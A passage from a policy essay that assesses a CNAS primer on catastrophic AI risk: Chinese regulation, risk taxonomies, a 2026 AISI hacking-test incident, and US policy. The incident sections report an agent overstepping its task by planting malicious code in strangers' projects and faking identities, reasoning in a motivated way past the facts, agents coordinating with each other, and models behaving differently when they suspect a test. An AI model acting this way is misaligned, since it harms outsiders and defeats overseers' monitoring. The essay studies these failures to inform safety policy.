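Drexel and Kelley thought in 2023 that much Chinese AI regulation served to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatened the regime. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, partly agree. The registration rules require models to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulations as a whole mostly address content and security rather than catastrophe. The committee's framework isn't binding. *AI Safety in China #23* adds that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that official guidelines on AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

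The evidence on safety culture is harder to reconcile with the primer. In 2023, Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as "somewhat peripheral". Two months after the primer, Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese views on AI safety had shifted significantly over the previous two years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Drexel and Withers acknowledge a budding interest in safety in China but give it little weight.

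Papers and pledges are evidence that China sees danger in AI, but they can't show how a company will behave when its model fails, and the $850 million spent after SARS is a good reason for doubt. China's leaders seem to want both to develop AI quickly and to control it. The draft five-year plan of March 2026 put AI first among frontier technologies and, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), also called for AI regulations to be refined further.

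### Where the accidents have happened

Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and they have become good at using it efficiently. Kyle Chan described in written testimony to a House committee how DeepSeek and Moonshot redesigned the part of a model that relates each word to the others, so that it needs less computation and memory. Drexel himself wrote in June 2026 that the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months. The shortage therefore delays dangerous capabilities in China more than it prevents them. It may also tempt companies to skimp on safety, since monitoring a model takes computing power too.

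Even a lag of several months means new kinds of accident will tend to appear in the United States first. Many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 fit this pattern, including the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Drexel and Kelley's supporters can reply that American accidents are easier to see. If American companies disclose eight accidents in ten and Chinese companies one in ten, eight American reports and one Chinese report would be consistent with ten accidents in each country. Anthropic's escapes strengthen this reply, because the affected companies learned of them only from Anthropic. A Chinese developer in the same position could have kept quiet. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't published the results.

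This is a good reason not to conclude that American developers are more careless, but it isn't evidence that China has had more accidents. Treating a lack of reported accidents in China as a sign of hidden ones makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, because reported accidents would also support it.

Tests of the models themselves are more useful, because outsiders can download many Chinese models and examine them. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) cites a US government evaluation from September 2025 in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That vulnerability to misuse is a serious flaw in DeepSeek's models, but someone could download and misuse them anywhere. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that Chinese models, and DeepSeek's in particular, tend to escalate in national security settings.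 This tendency may not be peculiar to China, since the three models that used nuclear weapons so readily in Payne's war games were all American.

"Red Lines" also makes a different argument from the primer's. It is mainly about the Chinese state using AI as an instrument of power and about other countries coming to depend on Chinese models, neither of which requires an accident.

### The race as an argument against safety rules

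Some critics object mainly to how Americans use warnings about China. In 2024, entrepreneurs and researchers said in an open letter that a proposed California AI safety bill would let "places like China take the lead", as Taipei Times (2024) reported. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Tse (2025) argued that the belief that China doesn't care about AI safety serves as an excuse for a "reckless race to the bottom".

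Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make the fullest version of this criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They contrast today's developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that supporters of rapid military AI now use the race with China as a reason to discard such limits, and that unreliable systems could leave American forces worse off against China. They cite Drexel and Kelley's article as one example of arms-race reasoning.

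That criticism is somewhat unfair to the article, which called for stronger safety work in the United States as well as limits on China. It fits "Promethean Rivalry" better. Drexel acknowledged there the fear that a race would jeopardize responsible development, but answered that the race was already under way with "no better feasible alternatives". He didn't call for weaker safety standards at home, but a company that wanted weaker standards could easily quote him.

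Drexel's position has since softened. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), written after he moved to the Hudson Institute, he still held that American companies pay much more attention to safety than Chinese ones. But he called the focus on a winner-takes-all race mistaken, and thought the United States could lead in setting international controls on AI in areas such as high-risk industries.

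This is a problem for the advice Drexel gave in 2025. He and Withers had argued in the primer that countries slightly behind in a technology race take the greatest risks to catch up. On that view, extending the American lead would reduce the danger only if China fell so far behind that catching up looked hopeless. In 2026, Drexel judged that neither country was likely to gain and hold such a lead. If both judgments are right, racing harder would mostly keep China slightly behind, where it would take the most risks.

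Cooperation looks a little more promising. Even in 2025, Drexel rated the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", the best of the four areas he considered. In April 2026, a delegation visited Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, and reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that it had found common ground.

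## Where misalignment stands beside accidents and misuse

The claim about China is mostly about accidents. The primer has no separate dimension for accidents, misuse or misalignment.

"Catalyzing Crisis" scatters misuse the most, with dangerous capabilities under the first dimension, adversarial attacks under the second, and release and proliferation under the third. Accidents are grouped more closely. About ten of the 22 issues concern unreliable systems or people who handle them badly, and all of these fall under technical safety challenges or integration into complex systems.

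CNAS gives misalignment a single entry, "Alignment, specification gaming", although specification gaming (earning the reward without doing the job) is only one form of misalignment. Loss of control, which can result from a malfunction as well as from misalignment, has a separate entry.

Four more issues are structural risks, meaning harm that comes from incentives and surroundings, with no single culprit or faulty part. They are competitive pressures, deficient safety cultures, underinvestment in safety research, and engineering memory. The last three issues (emergent capabilities, latent capabilities, and social resilience) matter whatever the cause of the harm.

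### Five other classifications

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, to the older pair of misuse and accident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has a different four. The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts published in February 2026, has three. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) is a database of risks collected from other people's lists. Peter Slattery and colleagues classified each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment.

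| Classification | Headings | Place of a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Drexel and Withers | New capabilities; technical safety challenges; integration into complex systems; conditions of development | One issue under technical safety challenges |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse; accident; structure | Accident |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use; AI race; organizational risks; rogue AIs | Rogue AIs |
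| Google DeepMind | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Misalignment |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malfunctions |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Entity; intent; timing | AI, intentional |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about harms that involve neither misuse nor malfunction, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. Suppose two rival countries both use AI to track submarines, and the software works perfectly. Each government fears that the other could destroy its hidden missiles, so each has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Misalignment would count as an accident in their scheme, because no person intends the harm. Grouping misalignment with accidents had few drawbacks in 2019, when few AI systems could pursue a wrong goal for more than a few steps.

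Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the primer in their categories of AI race and organizational risks, which cover much the same ground as its conditions of development. But they also make misaligned systems one of their four categories, under the label "rogue AIs." The label suggests a rebellion, although a system can do serious harm while pursuing the task somebody gave it.

Shah and colleagues distinguished misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake when it overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew that its developer wouldn't want the resulting damage and went ahead anyway, it would be misaligned. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, so they concentrated on misuse and misalignment.

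The International AI Safety Report puts both unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions, which lends some support to Drexel and Withers's decision to place misalignment next to ordinary faults. However, loss of control is one of only two subjects under malfunctions in the report's 2026 edition, while alignment is one of six issues under Drexel and Withers's heading.

Slattery and colleagues avoid the question of what a machine knows by defining an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. In this sense, a chess program sacrifices a knight intentionally, whether or not it has a mind. The first version of their repository coded 777 risks from 43 documents. AI systems caused 51 percent of them and people caused 34 percent, while the rest had another cause or an unclear one. 35 percent were intentional and 37 percent were unintentional. These percentages show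 how often researchers describe each kind of risk, not how likely it is.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin calls the choice of headings in this literature "fairly subjective". Chin rates each risk on several scales instead, including whether a person intends it and whether the AI system is competent at what it does. These two scales show why misalignment is awkward for anyone who starts from misuse and accident. In misuse, a person intends harm and a competent system helps. In the simplest kind of accident, nobody intends harm and the system fails at its task. A misaligned system is competent and does harm that no person intended, so it resembles misuse in one way and an accident in the other. (The fourth combination is a would-be poisoner whose chatbot gives a useless recipe.)

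### The July 2026 test

AISI's hacking evaluation in July 2026 is a good case for comparing these schemes because both AISI and the model's developer investigated it at length. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network.

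UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included actions that affected real people and organizations.

The worst run began with a human error in the task instructions, which wrongly ruled out the route the designers had intended, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project owned by people unconnected to the test, expecting the machine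 to download it.

Mythos 5 submitted the code and wrote to the maintainers as if it were a person. An outside developer opened the code in a protected environment and warned the maintainers, so Mythos 5 invented another person to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code, but Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but it acknowledged that they had sometimes come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

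| Classification | Place of the July test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drexel and Withers | Several issues, under all four dimensions | No single place |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | The harm came from skilled, deliberate steps |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs, with organizational risks | The agent was working on its assigned task |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment or a mistake | The answer depends on what the model knew |
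| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions | People soon stopped it, so it wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI, intentional | Anthropic had released the model, but AISI tested it without its usual safeguards, so the timing is unclear |

None of the schemes naturally classifies the incident as misuse. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, which gave them no permission to attack anything else, and nobody there wanted them to deceive a stranger. Someone could still argue for misuse because, as the news site Semafor observed, AISI was testing the agents' skill at attacking computers, so in a sense they did what AISI had asked.

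The MIT coding is awkward here because Mythos 5 had been on the market since June, but not in the form that AISI tested. AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents inside research organizations as well as from people who misuse public models. A scheme that recorded only what happens after release would miss the first kind of harm, as would a regulator who waited for a model to go on sale.

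### Mistake or misalignment

Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was deceiving were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest error, its deception in the July test was a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense of the word, and better information should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI with simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, removed some misleading words, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays they let Mythos 5 continue, and in others they asked it whether the attack was allowed and whom it would harm.

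With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its conduct didn't change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

An honest mistake should have disappeared once the facts were available. The agent on the power grid, for example, would presumably stop overloading a line once somebody told it about the maintenance. But Mythos 5 could use the facts to answer a question and still fail to use them in its work. A direct order had far more effect than giving it the facts, which helps an operator who foresees what to forbid. However, AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

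Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models used to conclude that the maintainer wasn't real. Many of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Other answers included the argument that a proper test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. Every bad argument favored carrying on. Random errors would sometimes have favored stopping, so the researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which a wish to finish the task influences the conclusion.

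This doesn't fit well on either side of Google DeepMind's line. A builder who is short of gravel might persuade himself that the heap on a neighbor's drive is abandoned. He may sincerely believe it, but he wouldn't have made the same error about a heap he didn't need, so calling his conduct a mistake leaves out the reason for it. I lean toward misalignment for the July test too, because the errors were so one-sided and the facts made so little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model and had to rely heavily on what the models wrote.

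Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays. The figure fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" explains why it rarely stopped.

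The two groups intervened at different times, which may explain why the 13 percent looks inconsistent with AISI's results. AISI added its facts when Mythos 5 was already about to submit malicious code, while Anthropic's successful edits came before the attack started. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, which may affect its behavior more than statements in a summary do. If momentum is the right explanation, a check before the first hostile step is much more useful than the same check later.

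### Other models in the same position

One bad run could be a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had already failed at its task and could try to get further by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
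| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In the table's last column, GPT-5.5 never attacked, mainly because it found no workable way to do so. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have found one. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack, in 7 and 32 percent of runs. This is the pattern one would expect from misalignment, where an upgrade makes the harm worse. The later Anthropic models show that the pattern isn't inevitable, since Mythos 5.1 attacked in only one of 300 runs.

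The figures aren't precise measures of character. The reasons come from the models' written reasoning and were often mixed. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher with more room. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently in a real network, though attacking an outsider was against its instructions in the exercise too.

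### Whether the issues had to combine

The July test supports a modest version of the primer's claim that its issues are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination.

Mythos 5 had dangerous hacking skills and an alignment problem. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, which is a safety culture problem. There was also some emergent behavior. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

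Neither the setting nor the model seems to have been enough alone. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The other six models also had the same kind of internet access and ran without their filters, but they took such action in only one of 79 runs, or 1.3 percent. The open setting seldom caused trouble without a model inclined to exploit it. The setting seems to have mattered too, since Anthropic says the safeguards it ships with Fable 5, a model on general release, would have flagged the behavior immediately.

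This comparison is rough because the runs with Mythos 5 weren't independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and because the faulty instructions may not have affected every model equally. The faulty instructions probably made the agents' overstepping worse without being necessary for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten runs with the error, Mythos 5 attacked the part of the test network that the instructions had wrongly placed off limits. But AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

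The July test wasn't a catastrophe, so it can't confirm the claim about catastrophes. More generally, an investigator who looks for contributing causes will nearly always find several, so testing the claim would require looking for cases where a single issue is enough. Biological misuse may come close. Chin describes the path from a capable model to an attack as direct and linear. A terrorist with a sufficiently helpful model doesn't need the hospital's staff to trust a machine too much, or the developer to be racing a rival, though either could make the outcome worse.

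Faults also combine differently when a system is misaligned. Ordinary faults line up by chance, but a misaligned system can search for a way through. Suppose an organization has 100 possible routes for an attack and closes each with 99 percent reliability. A fault that strikes one route at random gets through 1 percent of the time. An agent that tries all 100 gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent of the time. Mythos 5 behaved more like the agent. When the permitted methods failed, it searched until it found a weakness in somebody else's project. A risk estimate that multiplied the chances of separate faults would have been far too low.

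### What the primer's arrangement is good for

AISI could act without settling any of these questions. It shut down the runs within an hour of the alert, and by August 4 it had announced new internet limits, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Twelve weeks after the alert, its researchers still called motivated reasoning a hypothesis, so an official who had to choose between "mistake" and "misalignment" before opening a file would have been delayed for most of the autumn.

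The primer's dimensions suit this kind of work because they direct attention to things people can change, such as what a model can do, how it fails, what it is connected to and how much care its operators take. Two officials who disagree about whether a machine can intend anything could still agree to restrict its internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

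A heading like "rogue AIs" can also narrow an investigation too quickly. If everybody had concentrated on what was wrong with Mythos 5, they might have paid less attention to the faulty instructions and the missing monitoring, both of which were AISI's responsibility. Setup errors also played a part in a separate group of incidents during tests at Anthropic. Anthropic says Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model in that position has much better reason to believe that its targets aren't real. The model's conduct may need correcting in both cases, but the people who set up the tests made different errors.

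### What it hides

Calibration and alignment problems often need different defenses, because a misaligned system can respond to the defenses used against it. A weakness of the primer's list is that it puts the two next to each other, so an official choosing defenses could reasonably assume that similar methods work for both.

Monitoring for misalignment differs from monitoring for ordinary faults, such as a failing pump's unusual noise, because a model's written reasoning can include a reassuring explanation of its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A system's own log is a sensible place to start with an ordinary fault, but a monitor for misalignment also needs evidence from another source, such as a list of the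 machines that really belong to the test.

Backups are another example. A second pump makes a hospital safer if the same fault is unlikely to affect both pumps at once. Two agents built on the same model share its tendencies, and in July one agent left help for others that were supposed to be working separately. A second copy could therefore add to the danger it was meant to reduce. This could happen without a secret plan, since leaving useful notes for the next worker is normal in most jobs.

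Testing is the hardest case because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas a bridge carries a test load the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. The newer Claude models that rarely attacked also suspected they were in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI won't credit training with confidence, because the models' suspicion could also explain the drop in attacks. An agency that bought Opus 5.5 because of its perfect score would be assuming that better training explains the score.

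Google DeepMind's classification is better for this purpose because officials who use it have to ask whether ordinary safety engineering will be enough. But it also requires someone to judge what the system knew. Officials could avoid that judgment by asking, for each technical issue in the primer, whether the system's behavior would change in response to the safeguard. The answer is usually no for calibration but sometimes yes for alignment, and when it is yes, more of the same testing won't be enough. Without a question like this, alignment is easy to overlook among the other 21 issues, and none of the primer's recommendations mentions it.

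An official who has read about motivated reasoning might make the opposite error and dismiss every bad result from a simulation, arguing that the model knew it wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this because models also describe real work as simulated. They cite OpenAI, which found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. If that rate applied to individual tasks, a company's agents would treat about 7,600 of every million real tasks as possibly simulated.

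## The primer's five recommendations

Drexel and Withers make five recommendations in the primer's executive summary, and most of them address one dimension more than the others.

| Recommendation, in brief | Dimension it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Use "catastrophic risks" and "existential risks" precisely | None in particular |
| Have agencies study the risks of AI in high-impact domains | Integration into complex systems |
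| Develop better tests of foundation models' capabilities | New capabilities |
| Plan for AI catastrophes abroad, and make the United States more resilient | Conditions of AI development |
| Set up international measures to limit catastrophes | Integration into complex systems; conditions of AI development |

Governments have since acted on most of these subjects for reasons of their own, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

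### "Catastrophic", "existential" and "super intelligence"

Drexel and Withers ask AI companies, officials and journalists to distinguish between "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Some legislators have become more precise. California's SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk".

In September 2026, President Trump signed an order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The change makes the government's vocabulary vaguer, because researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, the kind that features in most arguments about extinction. Someone who hears of a "super intelligence failure" at a federal agency now can't tell whether a payroll program has miscalculated overtime or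 people have lost control of a very powerful system.

Officials also need terms that help them decide who should respond. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS (2025) published 17 months after the primer, Egan, Michaels and Withers want federal agencies to agree on what counts as an "AI incident". They would distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that put infrastructure or national security at risk.

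AISI's July 2026 test would be hard to place on that list. An agency could call it a system failure, but its staff might then look for something broken, even though Mythos 5 had worked skillfully. A separate entry for systems that competently do the wrong thing would help.

### AI in high-impact domains

The primer asks the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, to study more holistically what happens when people build AI into fields such as finance, biosecurity and nuclear command. Drexel and Withers wanted this work to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with its testing and reporting requirements for AI developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

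Biden also issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, it directed the government to lead in safe AI development and set up frameworks for governing AI. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

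In 2024, Drexel and Withers saw an opportunity to reduce the risks early, because people had barely begun to build AI into high-risk domains. There is much less time for that now. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. In the June memorandum, Trump gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can get the newest models quickly.

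The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump also ordered standard testing methods and asked for plans for a test range, if Congress provides the money.

Testing software alone would miss many of the problems of integrating AI into complex systems, since these arise from how people and the system interact. A test range would be more useful if ordinary crews worked there for full shifts and the AI sometimes failed without warning. FAS's *Converging Risks* proposes similar human-factors testing for high-risk uses, along with independent review and audit logs.

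The memorandum calls for an AI curriculum for national security staff. This training also needs testing, because a short course might increase automation bias. Agencies could give staff the same exercise before and after the course, with the AI giving some wrong answers.

One provision could make a loss of control harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sound, because an army can't rely on equipment that a supplier might switch off during a dispute. But the developer may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw, perhaps through an incident at another customer, so somebody in government needs the authority to approve a shutdown immediately, at any hour.

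### Tests of foundation models

Foundation models are general-purpose models that people adapt for many uses. When the primer appeared, the United States already had an AI Safety Institute to test them, founded in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help people with biological and nuclear weapons.

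CAISI had little money for this. Egan and colleagues put its funding for fiscal year 2025 at $10 million to $20 million, while Britain's AISI was due to receive $88 million for 2026. They propose $59.2 million a year. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 employees, at an average salary of $190,000 plus 80 percent for benefits and overhead. Another $20 million would pay for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total equals about 0.05 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024.

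Companies also have reasons not to cooperate with testers, partly because testing less can make them look safer. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism for this, although later tests found similar behavior in several rival models. Egan and colleagues also report that lawyers advised one leading developer against helping the government assess weapons risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

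Trump took a further step on June 2, 2026, with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

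The order's definition covers only part of the danger from new capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The time limit also suits tests of hacking better than tests of biology. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to break into AISI's simulated network, whereas Hong and colleagues gave their novices eight weeks in the laboratory. The government could still run shorter biological tests, but an eight-week laboratory trial would have to start much earlier in a model's development.

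Secrecy makes the scheme hard for outsiders to judge. In September 2026, a coalition asked Trump, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to release the framework for early access. There is a good case for keeping the tests classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn from the tasks, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who gets early access and how the government chooses them.

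### Catastrophes abroad

Drexel and Withers want the government to plan for AI catastrophes that start in other countries and to limit the damage by making the United States more resilient. This follows from their claim about China, but the case for resilience doesn't depend on that claim, because good backups help protect a hospital whether an attack begins in China or the United States.

The June order included some practical work of this kind. Trump gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Such organizations often have few technical staff, so they may benefit more than a large bank. But the measures deal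 with computer security and would do little against an outbreak or a market crash.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. Drexel and Withers similarly hold that preparing for catastrophes and pursuing AI's benefits go together. FAS sensibly warns that resilience shouldn't become an excuse for risks that could have been prevented earlier.

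Plans also go out of date. According to Egan and colleagues, the government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and didn't substantially revise it for eight years. It released a draft update in late 2024 but hadn't finished it by November 2025. An AI incident plan from 2016 would have been written before ChatGPT existed.

Where a catastrophe begins matters most for early warning, because a foreign government may hide the first signs. In the June memorandum, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. That priority could cover accidents, but analysts who mainly watch for powerful rivals could miss the signs of an accident, such as a Chinese company suddenly withdrawing a model or a hospital network going offline without explanation.

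### International measures

Drexel and Withers suggest that the United States and its allies build on existing norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was valuable because the two countries agree on so little about nuclear arms. But it was short, had no means of verification, and covered only the decision itself. A government could honor it while using AI to interpret radar signals or advise its leader that an attack was under way.

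The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons and required a review every year. Annual reviews make sense when the technology changes so fast, but other countries may be less willing to adopt an American rule as a norm if the United States might change it the next year.

The Trump administration is much less interested in broad agreements. At a summit in India in February 2026, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The news site MeriTalk notes that the summit's New Delhi Declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, whereas the Bletchley Declaration focused heavily on safety.

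Narrower cooperation has continued. In September 2025, the United States and Britain agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including work toward best practices for measuring AI models. That month, Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. Egan and colleagues caution that this would take a lot of research, since verification has long been a weakness of the treaty.

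"Catalyzing Crisis" also suggests talks with China on how to respond to AI incidents, involving officials, academics and companies. It cites as a precedent the agreement on assistance after nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed after Chernobyl. Such talks could also support the primer's advice on catastrophes abroad, because Chinese engineers who already knew whom to call might give a warning before their government announced anything, if the authorities let them.

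### What the recommendations leave out

None of the five headline recommendations in the summary is aimed mainly at technical safety challenges, and none is aimed at alignment or underinvestment in safety research, both of which CNAS lists among the primer's 22 issues.

Of the five recommendations, better testing comes closest to addressing misalignment, but the primer's wording concerns capabilities, meaning what a model can do. A test for misalignment has to measure what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Suppose a model attacks an outsider in one of every 1,000 tasks. A trial of 200 tasks would have an 82 percent chance of including no attacks (0.999^200), yet a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about 1,000 attacks. The same 200 tasks could be enough to show whether the model can break into a network when told to.

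Security officials don't train leading models, which might justify the omission, but their agencies do fund research. Under the 2025 Action Plan, CAISI was to work with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and resistance to adversarial attacks. In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. He specified no funding, so it is too early to say how much research will follow.

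The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". This comes close to alignment but leaves out an important part of it, choosing the right objectives. Research on steerability could help with the game-playing agent that ignored the coin, but not with a badly chosen objective like the complaint-closing chatbot's.

The memorandum's definition of AI incident response has a similar weakness. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and attacks. A misaligned system may show none of these signs, since its measured performance can keep improving while it does harm.

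The five headline recommendations also include no direct remedy for poor safety cultures at AI companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 does address this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, and in December they agreed to these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

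| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

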